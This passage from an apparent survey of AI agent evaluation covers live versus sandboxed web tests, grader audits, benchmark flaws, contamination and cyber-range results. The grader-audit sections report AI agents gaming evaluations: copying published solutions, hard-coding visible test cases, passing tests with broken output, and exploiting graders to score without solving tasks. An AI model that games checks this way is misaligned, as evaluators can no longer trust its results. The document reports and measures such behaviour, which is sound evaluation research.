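| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 30% |

On WebArena, the agents often gave up. With a network error, the average run lasted about 3 steps instead of 13 because the agent reported that the task was impossible. On WebVoyager, the server error did less damage because the harness included an instruction to go to Google after an error, and the agent could continue from there. That instruction did not help with network errors.

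Kara and colleagues then added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. On WebVoyager, this raised the success rate to 41% for both kinds of fault, almost as high as without any fault. On WebArena, success rose only partway back, to 7.1% after network errors and 9.0% after server errors. On REAL, success after network errors fell slightly further, to 3.6%. A single instruction in the harness can remove most of a gap between two settings for one agent, but it may not work for another.

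Training can also help agents recover from errors. In the 2026 version of the study, Kara and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on runs that contained a failure and a recovery. Its error recovery rate rose by 89% in relative terms.

The figures show what happens when a fault occurs, but not how often faults occur. If one WebVoyager task in twenty hit a network error, the overall success rate would fall only from 42% to 40%. The 42% also includes the effects of any faults the live websites had during the test. Added faults can also exaggerate the problem. When the researchers delayed the scripts that make pages interactive, the WebVoyager agent did no worse, but agents on the copied websites were more sensitive because the copies load fewer scripts, so each delay affects more of the page.

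Every model the researchers tried had trouble with a deceptive pop-up that appeared during the 112 REAL tasks. It offered free bitcoin, and its large green button led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL, which clicked it least often of three models, did so in 97. Some agents then tried to continue their task on the wrong site. In one shopping task, the agent typed "laptop" into the search bar of a prank website. The agents could usually get past ordinary pop-ups with a close button, so a test with only those would have missed the weakness.

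GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may handle all these faults better. The experiment is stronger evidence that a clean test can miss a serious weakness than of how current agents perform.

### Planning in advance and acting step by step

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) avoids the problem of uncredited valid actions by checking plans with a program that encodes the rules of each task. The program accepts any sequence of allowed actions that reaches the goal.

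The 50 tasks covered five domains, including moving packages by truck and plane and assigning hospital patients to beds. Ten of the tasks had no solution. In the offline test, the model read a description and returned a complete plan. In the online test, which ran in a sandbox, an agent could look up the rules, inspect the current state and carry out one action at a time. In both tests, a task failed if any action broke the rules.

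The researchers tested four models, using six prompting methods offline and three kinds of harness online. The table gives the average success rates on the solvable tasks.

| Domain | Complete plan in advance | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 7% |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 46% | 38% |
| Delivering packages | 30% | 15% |
| Assigning traffic to servers | 56% | 34% |
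| Assigning patients to beds | 28% | 11% |

Online success was lower in every domain. The best offline combination, GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best online combination, also with GPT-4o, solved 40.0%. That comparison favors the offline test because the offline score is the best of six prompts and the online score is the best of three harnesses. But when the researchers compared the simplest version of each, GPT-4o still solved more tasks offline (57.5%) than online (40.0%), as did the other three models.

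Acting did not have to be harder than planning offline, because an agent could look up the full description with four calls, write a complete plan as it would offline, and then carry it out action by action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent would do at least as well as the offline planner if it had enough calls left, and every successful offline plan in the experiment fit within the call limit. The shortfall must therefore come from how the model behaved in the harness, not from the environment.

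The agents inspected the current state before only 7% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Actions that broke the rules caused 84% of failures on the solvable tasks, and checking more often might have prevented many of these errors. But a lack of checking doesn't explain why the agents did worse than offline planners, which cannot check at all. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to one action after another before they had a complete plan.

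Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review every proposed action, barely changed the share of runs that ended in a forbidden action. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state itself. More runs also reached the call limit, because each rejected proposal used up a call.

The test's rules removed one of the main advantages of acting, the chance to recover from a mistake. A real system might reject a forbidden action and let the agent try something else, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge would favor online agents. They also ran each combination only once and chose older models that do not reason at length before answering. Even so, online success matched or exceeded offline success in 3 of the 20 model-domain pairings, and agents solved 5 of the 40 solvable tasks more often online.

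### Information that arrives during the task

In many real tasks, the user changes the request or the agent learns something new partway through. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that assist people wearing smart glasses. The agent sees video from the glasses and carries out requests on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. For example, the user might be holding tortillas and ask the agent to add them to a shopping cart.

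Six models attempted three versions of the same 200 tasks, all in a sandbox. The average success rate was 86.1% when the agent received the final request as text and did not have to interpret a video. It fell to 64.2% in the version that the researchers call "offline", where the agent received the whole video and all the user's requests before it started. It was 63.4% in the "online" version, where the video and requests arrived while the agent was working.

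Writing out the request raised the average by about 22 points, because the evaluator had already done part of the agent's work. The timing of the information hardly changed the average. Individual models scored between 3.5 points lower and 3.0 points higher online, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The set of tasks the agents completed changed more than their average success rates did. The model qwen3.5-27b succeeded on 83 of the 200 tasks offline and 82 online, but its outcome changed on 53 of them. Online, it failed 27 tasks that it had passed offline, about a third of its offline successes, and passed 26 that it had failed.

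Each model attempted each of these 200 tasks only once in each version, so some of the 53 changes are probably random. It is unclear how many the timing caused.

The average also stayed stable partly because online testing lowered scores on some kinds of task and raised them on others. When later video showed that an earlier choice was wrong, four of the six models did worse online and none did better. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro completed 13 of these 15 tasks offline and 8 online. But when the user referred to an object by its position, and the agent could ask which one the user meant, the same model completed 3 of 12 tasks offline and 8 online. With so few tasks of each kind, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

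In another experiment, the user changed the request either while the agent was working or after it had finished, to isolate the effect of actions the agent had already taken. The final request and the 20-step limit were the same in both cases. On 98 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 73.5% of the time when the change came during the work and 53.1% when it came afterwards. The success rate of GPT-6.1 Terra, the best model, fell from 89.8% to 81.6%.

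Late changes left the agents with fewer steps and sometimes with earlier work to undo. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 26 tasks when the change came early but failed them when it came late. In 20 of these failures, it had found a complete correct answer but left something extra on the website. In one case, the agent saved a video about ironing T-shirts, and the user then asked for a video about how to operate the iron. The agent saved a suitable one but did not remove the first, even though it had steps left. A test that starts every task from a clean website would not detect this problem.

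### Direction and size of the gaps

None of these studies tested the same agents on the same tasks offline, in a sandbox and live, and several changed more than one condition at a time. The last column of the table gives the change in success from the first condition to the second.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Agents and nearly all of 90 web tasks | Recorded pages with strict scoring to live websites | 4 to 38 points higher |
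| Zheng and colleagues | The same | Recorded pages with one mismatch allowed to live websites | From 16 points lower to 26 higher |
| *WebCanvas* | Models and 40 web tasks | Recorded pages to live websites, with different scoring | From 2.5 points lower to 7.5 higher |
| Zhu and colleagues | Models, harness and search tasks | Saved pages to the live web | 7 to 38 points lower |
| Zhu and colleagues | Models, tasks and criteria for success | Original harness to a common one | From 54 points lower to 49 higher |
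| Kara and colleagues | Agents and web tasks | No added fault to a network or server error | 7 to 40 points lower |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Models and 40 solvable planning tasks | Complete plan to one action at a time, with different prompts | 9 to 23 points lower, depending on the domain |
| Chen and colleagues | Models, harness and 200 tasks on simulated websites | Information before the task to information during it | From 3.5 points lower to 3.0 higher |

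## What audits of tasks and graders found

A benchmark can score an agent inaccurately even when it runs the agent on whole tasks in a live environment. Shortcuts, leaked answers and lenient graders raise scores, while broken tasks and rigid graders lower them. Auditors look for these faults by reading the tasks closely, trying to pass them without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, and comparing the grader's results with human judgments.

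### Web agents: from 90% to 61%

In early 2025, WebVoyager was the most widely used live test of web agents. It has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and several developers had reported success rates near 90%. To find out how much skill such a score required, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. The agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

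Xue and colleagues then assembled a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They adapted many tasks from Mind2Web, but 47% of the 650 old tasks they checked had become impossible or had an outdated solution. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 new tasks. It solved 3% of the hard ones, which take a person at least 11 steps.

Human graders then judged six agents on the full set. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%. OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator on WebVoyager.

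Both benchmarks use live websites, so that 26-point drop does not measure the effect of live testing. Their tasks and rules differ. On Online-Mind2Web, agents had to start from a given website and could not use Google. On its easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, Operator still completed 83% and Claude 90%, so the earlier figures may have been roughly right for simple requests.

Lenient grading probably explains another part of the drop. WebVoyager's own judge is an AI model that reads the agent's final answer along with the screenshots. Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in the agent's answer often led this judge to pass failed runs. The judge produced at least one of the high scores, the one for an agent called Browser Use.

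Akkil and colleagues had two people check every WebVoyager task and found 11 types of fault, some of which made tasks easier. About 15% of the tasks asked for facts that a model might remember or find with one search, such as the men's 100-metre world record. An agent that got stuck on the intended website could also look for the answer elsewhere. Other faults made tasks harder or impossible. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, and evaluators replaced them in different ways.

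Operator completed 68.6% of a revised set of 535 tasks, with success rates ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faulty grading either, because Akkil and colleagues removed easy tasks, added new ones and required agents to stay on the named website.

### Where Online-Mind2Web stands now

Published scores on Online-Mind2Web now vary widely. The best result on Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. GPT-5 scored 32.0% in another harness. The leaderboard's newest models date from August 2025, and Princeton has paused updates.

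The company Browser Use lists 97% for its own agent and 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and marks the data behind OpenAI's figure as not public. It lists 86% for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, while Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, which collects published scores, lists 90.5% for what appears to be the same agent. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page warns that scores can depend heavily on who or what graded the runs.

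Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge for the benchmark, called WebJudge. It lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses them and the agent's actions to judge whether the run succeeded. It does not read the agent's final answer. With GPT-4o, its verdicts matched human judgments on 84% of runs and overstated the success rates of all six agents, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. With o4-mini, its verdicts matched on 86% of runs and understated all six success rates, by an average of 3.8 points.

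OSU NLP, a research group at Ohio State University, runs the official leaderboard and ranks human-graded and automatically graded results separately. It has outsourced the human grading to Careerflow. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists a price of $3,500 per agent and puts WebJudge's error at 6% to 10%, though Careerflow has an interest in selling human grading. The newest agents probably complete far more of these tasks than Operator did in 2025, but a developer's 97% is comparable with a human-graded 61% only if the grading was equally strict.

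### Rigid rules and lenient judges

Many sandbox tests use a rule-based grader, a program that compares the agent's answer or the final state of the website with a fixed key. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) checked such graders against experts, using 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. The graders passed only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent failed because it named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule accepted only the park's name.

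The rules also passed some failed runs, which made up 16% of their passes. But missed successes were more common, so the rules counted only about two-thirds as many successes as the experts did.

The AI judges in the study tended to count too many runs as successes. About 30% of the runs that even the most precise judge passed were failures. One judge passed an agent that had only put a box of cereal in the shopping cart when the user had asked it to buy the cereal. The table shows success rates on WebArena by type of grader.

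| Model | Experts | Rule-based grader | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Both automatic graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o's success rate to be 9 points higher. The rule-based grader underestimated Claude's success rate by 24 points but Qwen2.5-VL's by only 4, so applying the same correction to every model would not fix the scores.

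### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) by running the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR compared these grades with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written a patch.

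Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches would be merged for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average difference was 35 points.

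Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests did not detect this. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A score based on tests alone therefore overstates how much of the agents' code a project could use as it is.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. In this sample, weak tests were a much larger problem than overly strict ones.

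### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on that benchmark rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it. Software reviewed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

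Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. Their classification makes it possible to sort the faults by direction:

| Effect on scores | Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | The grading software or test environment is faulty | 247 |
| Lower | The tests require something the instructions do not mention | 141 |
| Lower | The instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
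| Higher | The tests check too little | 34 |
| Higher | The instructions give away part of the solution | 22 |
| Unclear | Other | 21 |

In one task with an unstated requirement, the instructions told the agent to use a folder's name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". In another task, which had weak tests, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for reuse, but a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

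Faults that lower scores affected seven times as many tasks as faults that raise them, but this does not mean that the original scores were too low. Many of the repairs to grading software only reduced the number of irrelevant tests it ran, and may have changed few results. A single leak can also affect many tasks. With internet access, one leading model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these tasks. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

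Copying an answer does not always inflate a score, since the model could solve the 237 tasks without copying. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) therefore reserves its highest severity rating for cases where access to forbidden material led to a pass.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks without internet access. Fixing the benchmark eliminated nearly all of the failures that broken tasks would have caused, but it also made some tasks easier, because the repaired instructions state more of what the tests require. The score also does not show whether maintainers would accept the code.

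### Searching only the passes

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for undeserved passes on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each patch that had passed, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for those the patch seemed to violate. The agent kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second AI agent then rejected tests for anything the instructions did not request.

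Of 4,487 runs that passed the original tests, 1,545 (34%) failed at least one of the new tests. One agent had to produce a smaller compressed file, so it cut off the end of the file. The result passed the original size test but was unreadable.

Counting these runs as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The correction could only lower the rate, because Yao and colleagues did not look for good patches among the 4,375 failing runs. On a benchmark with as many overly strict tests as the original SWE-Bench Pro, checking the failing runs too might have produced a smaller correction. The experts in the study by Lù and colleagues graded both passing and failing runs, so their results show the net error, at least for the models and web tasks they covered.

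### High scores on familiar cases

A developer who keeps adjusting an agent to raise its score on a fixed set of cases may end up with an agent that handles little else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having coding agents build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agent received written requirements and could test its work on two visible cases. The evaluators then ran the finished agent on six unseen cases.

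In 11 of the 50 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but these 11 agents averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. One coding agent had written the two visible cases directly into its program.

Some of this drop occurs because the unseen cases were designed to test requirements that the visible ones leave out. The comparison is fairer for tasks in which the coding agent had to improve an existing agent, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the average improvement was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. Luck may explain part of that difference, since the evaluators kept whichever version had the highest visible score.

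Visible cases still helped. In a smaller experiment, three translation agents built without visible cases all scored zero on unseen papers, while three built with two visible cases averaged 34.

### Test answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes this from contamination during a test, when an agent finds the answer by searching. Blocking internet access can prevent the second kind but not the first.

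*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites unusually direct signs of contamination from Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of the model Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the audit, 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts contained grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while none of its predecessor's did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

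In a replication, the related model Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. In a music task, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. An AI judge counted these cases, and a model might guess some of the rules, since choir voices have conventional ranges. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the increase between versions.

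The same study compared 89 coding tasks with slightly modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 76% to 63%. Contamination or narrow training could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier finding that models locate the right file more often on SWE-bench Verified than elsewhere. It recommends comparing benchmark tasks with similar ones from the same project.

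Component scores can be contaminated too. After answering a question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash (a version without the later training that makes a model an assistant) wrote out other problems from the test with their solutions. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the test. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. That correction is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. The same correction lowered the average of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's base model by only 1.5 points. Leaks as large as ERNIE's could make component scores a poor guide to which model will make the better agent.

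### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the test software. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI system search ten popular agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. It found 219 flaws, such as answers the agent could access and graders that relied on results the agent could alter. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

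Because the system had instructions to look for exploits, these results show which exploits were possible but don't measure how much cheating contributed to any published score. But some agents cheat without such instructions. The study cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%. On WebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the system found no working exploits after at most three rounds. Closing these loopholes does not stop a grader from rejecting correct answers because of their wording, so a repaired WebArena could still fail an agent for naming Acadia National Park in a full sentence.

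## Simulated networks with and without defenders

Few of the tests described so far include anyone who tries to stop the agent. An agent that attacks a computer network may face defenders, and each failed attempt can alert them. Most security tests have no defenders, and many don't include a network either.

### Puzzles and ranges

The most common security tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluator sets up a system with a weakness and hides a short piece of text, the flag, which the agent can read only after exploiting that weakness. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The agent starts with little access and must reach a distant goal, such as control of the whole network, and each stage depends on what it found or gained earlier. A puzzle may also take many steps, but the evaluator has already chosen the system to attack and made sure it has a weakness.

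Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, moved from public puzzles to its own cyber ranges. The puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and poor at representing the monitoring on a real network.

Puzzles have also become too easy. The research organization RAND gave the same set to people in 2025 and to agents in 2026, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). The people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Novices and technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage. In the later test, Claude Code solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful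 security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

The 2025 trial was therefore a poor guide to what agents could do a few months later. Both the model and the harness had changed, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these puzzles, but it inferred this from how simple the researchers' instructions were and did not repeat the trial with novices. At least one result may also be too favorable, because one model used progress that another had left on the target system. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, since success against a passive system may not carry over to a company that is watching for attacks.

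### AISI's 32-step and seven-step ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Another range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles. The model was also the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven incomplete attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps.

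The puzzle score is 43 points higher than the completion rate, but the two tests contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of chaining steps together. The average number of steps completed is also hard to interpret. Completing 22 of 32 steps is 69% of the list, but an attacker who needs control of the network gains it only at the end.

When a test chains steps together, getting stuck early can also hide what an agent can do at later steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the result is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment. A separate test of the later steps could have measured that.

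A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports their results on its longest single tasks, six problems that each take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and all six every time once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process. On The Last Ones, however, the newer Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

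Models with near-perfect scores on single tasks can still fail the full chain in 4 to 7 runs out of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to conclude that models with equal single-task scores differ on the full chain, because two models that both complete it about half the time would differ by at least three runs in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Open-weight models provide a better comparison. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a simulated network where models have to connect the steps of an attack, it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network.

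GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly less computation than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cannot tell from such records whether a model lacks the skill for one step or has trouble sustaining a long operation, and only the second would be a failure specific to chains. AISI also gives the range results less weight than the single-task results because it has few ranges.

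### Larger computing budgets

A limit on computation can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI caps most single tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness lower the scores. Range runs can use up to 100 million tokens. Models kept completing more steps as their token budgets grew, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have gone further with more than 100 million. Recent models benefit most from extra computation.

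A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker who could restart freely might make dozens of attempts, and the success rate of a single run would then understate the threat.

Other features of the ranges make the scores too high. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the scoring did not penalize actions that would have triggered an alarm. The simulated attacker also began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but that the test could not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

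### A hardened network

By the summer, The Last Ones had become too easy to separate the best models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges. On December 1, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest, a fictional research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it.

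GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on The Last Ones but not on Zero Energy, which shows that success on one range can be a poor predictor of success on another. Zero Energy has different security and no planted route, so the comparison does not show which difference stopped the model. A planted route matters because it guarantees that a solution exists and that the range's designers have thought of it.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

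Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI agent responded to what that software detected. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A network configuration mistake gave the models a shorter route than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the outdated systems that accumulate in a real company.

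Most of these differences probably made the attack easier, although outdated systems and careless users would help an attacker in a real company. AISI also expects that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the agent's results. However, an attacker can count on two days of undisturbed experiments only if nobody is monitoring the network.

### Hints and unlisted flaws

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, measured how much an agent's success depends on information the evaluator supplies. In one part of their benchmark, the agent looks for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the other, it starts with an entry point to one of eight simulated company networks, which contain 156 internal machines in total, and tries to extend its access. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness performed best of the six AI systems tested.

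| Task | Little information | More concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Company networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

In the low-information condition, the agent received only an address. Hints could include the location and type of a vulnerability or, for the networks, a map and a list of known flaws. The hints doubled the success rate on web applications. A puzzle that points the agent to a vulnerable system reveals some of the same information, so its score does not measure part of the work of finding a way in.

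Even with hints, the agent failed most of the tasks, so it had difficulties beyond searching. Liu and colleagues report that the systems often failed to complete multi-step chains and got different results when they repeated a task. Some networks contain decoy machines, protective software or an operator who reacts to suspicious behavior. The agents set off decoys and left warning signs, although they got past some of the protective software.

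The benchmark can also understate ability, because its success rate counts only the vulnerabilities on its list. The agents found other real vulnerabilities that an attacker could use, including previously unknown ones in popular software.

*CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, describes a similar pattern of failures, in which models do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors. On this evidence alone, single-task tests would overestimate the risk, because they conceal failures and so make a model look more capable. Irregular argues from the same failures that these tests underestimate the risk, but that is true only if they also miss something that helps the attacker, such as the chance to find another route.

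### Retries when a failure can raise the alarm

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, assumes that a failure costs the attacker nothing. A simple model adds a cost. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defenders catch a failed attempt with probability q and end the attack. The attacker then either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and is back where it started. If S is the probability of eventual success,

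S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and therefore

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

| Success per attempt | No failures caught | 10% caught | 50% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

The 30% and 60% rows correspond to the completion rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If nobody catches failures and the agent can keep trying, all three agents eventually succeed, though the weakest takes longer. If the defenders catch half the failures, the strongest agent is almost eight times as likely to succeed as the weakest.

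If defenders catch some failures but not all, an agent's eventual success rate lies between its single-attempt score and its pass@k score for many attempts. To forecast that rate, an evaluator needs an estimate of q, the probability that defenders catch a failure, and can't get one from a simulated network without defenders.

Detection can also end an attack before it finishes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must be completed in order, each try works half the time, and the agent can retry after a failure. Without detection, the agent always finishes. If each failed try has a 1% chance of ending the attack, it finishes 73% of the time. At 10%, it finishes only 5% of the time. AISI's decision not to penalize alarms could therefore greatly affect the results on a range of this length, even if real defenders overlook most of what the agent does.

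The model leaves out several things that could help either side:

- *Attempts may not be independent.* If the network has no weakness that the agent can find, every attempt fails and retries are useless, however poor the monitoring.
- *The chance of success may change.* An agent can learn from a failure, and a defender can repair the weakness that it revealed.
- *Defenders may stop an attempt that was about to succeed.* Detection then lowers p as well as limiting retries.
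- *The attacker may not care which company it breaks into.* Getting caught by one company then costs it little, because it can try the next.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) directly tested how defenders affect an attacking agent. They ran an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated networks, then added AI agents that could secure the machines, watch for intruders and respond.

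The networks were difficult for the attacker even without defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 solves 93% of the puzzles in the widely used Cybench collection on the first attempt, but it captured 14 of 27 flags on a commercial training network and 67 of 164 in a set of eight simulated networks, where it had an hour per network. One run on the training network appeared to reach 19 flags, but the agent had looked up published solutions for five of them. Technical faults lowered other scores. In ten runs with the older Claude Opus 4.5, lost connections and stalled tools ended eight early with at most one flag each.

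The researchers added defenders to four networks. Each result below comes from one run, except where the table combines several similar defenses.

| Network | Defense | Without defenders | With defenders | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One machine | 6 flags | 4 flags | 67% |
| 6 machines | All machines | 6 flags | None | 0% |
| 30 machines | One machine | 20 flags | 18 to 21 flags | 90% to 105% |
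| 30 machines | All machines | 20 flags | None | 0% |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 machines | 6 machines | 55% |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 machines | 11 machines | 100% |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | None | 0% |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines | None | 0% |

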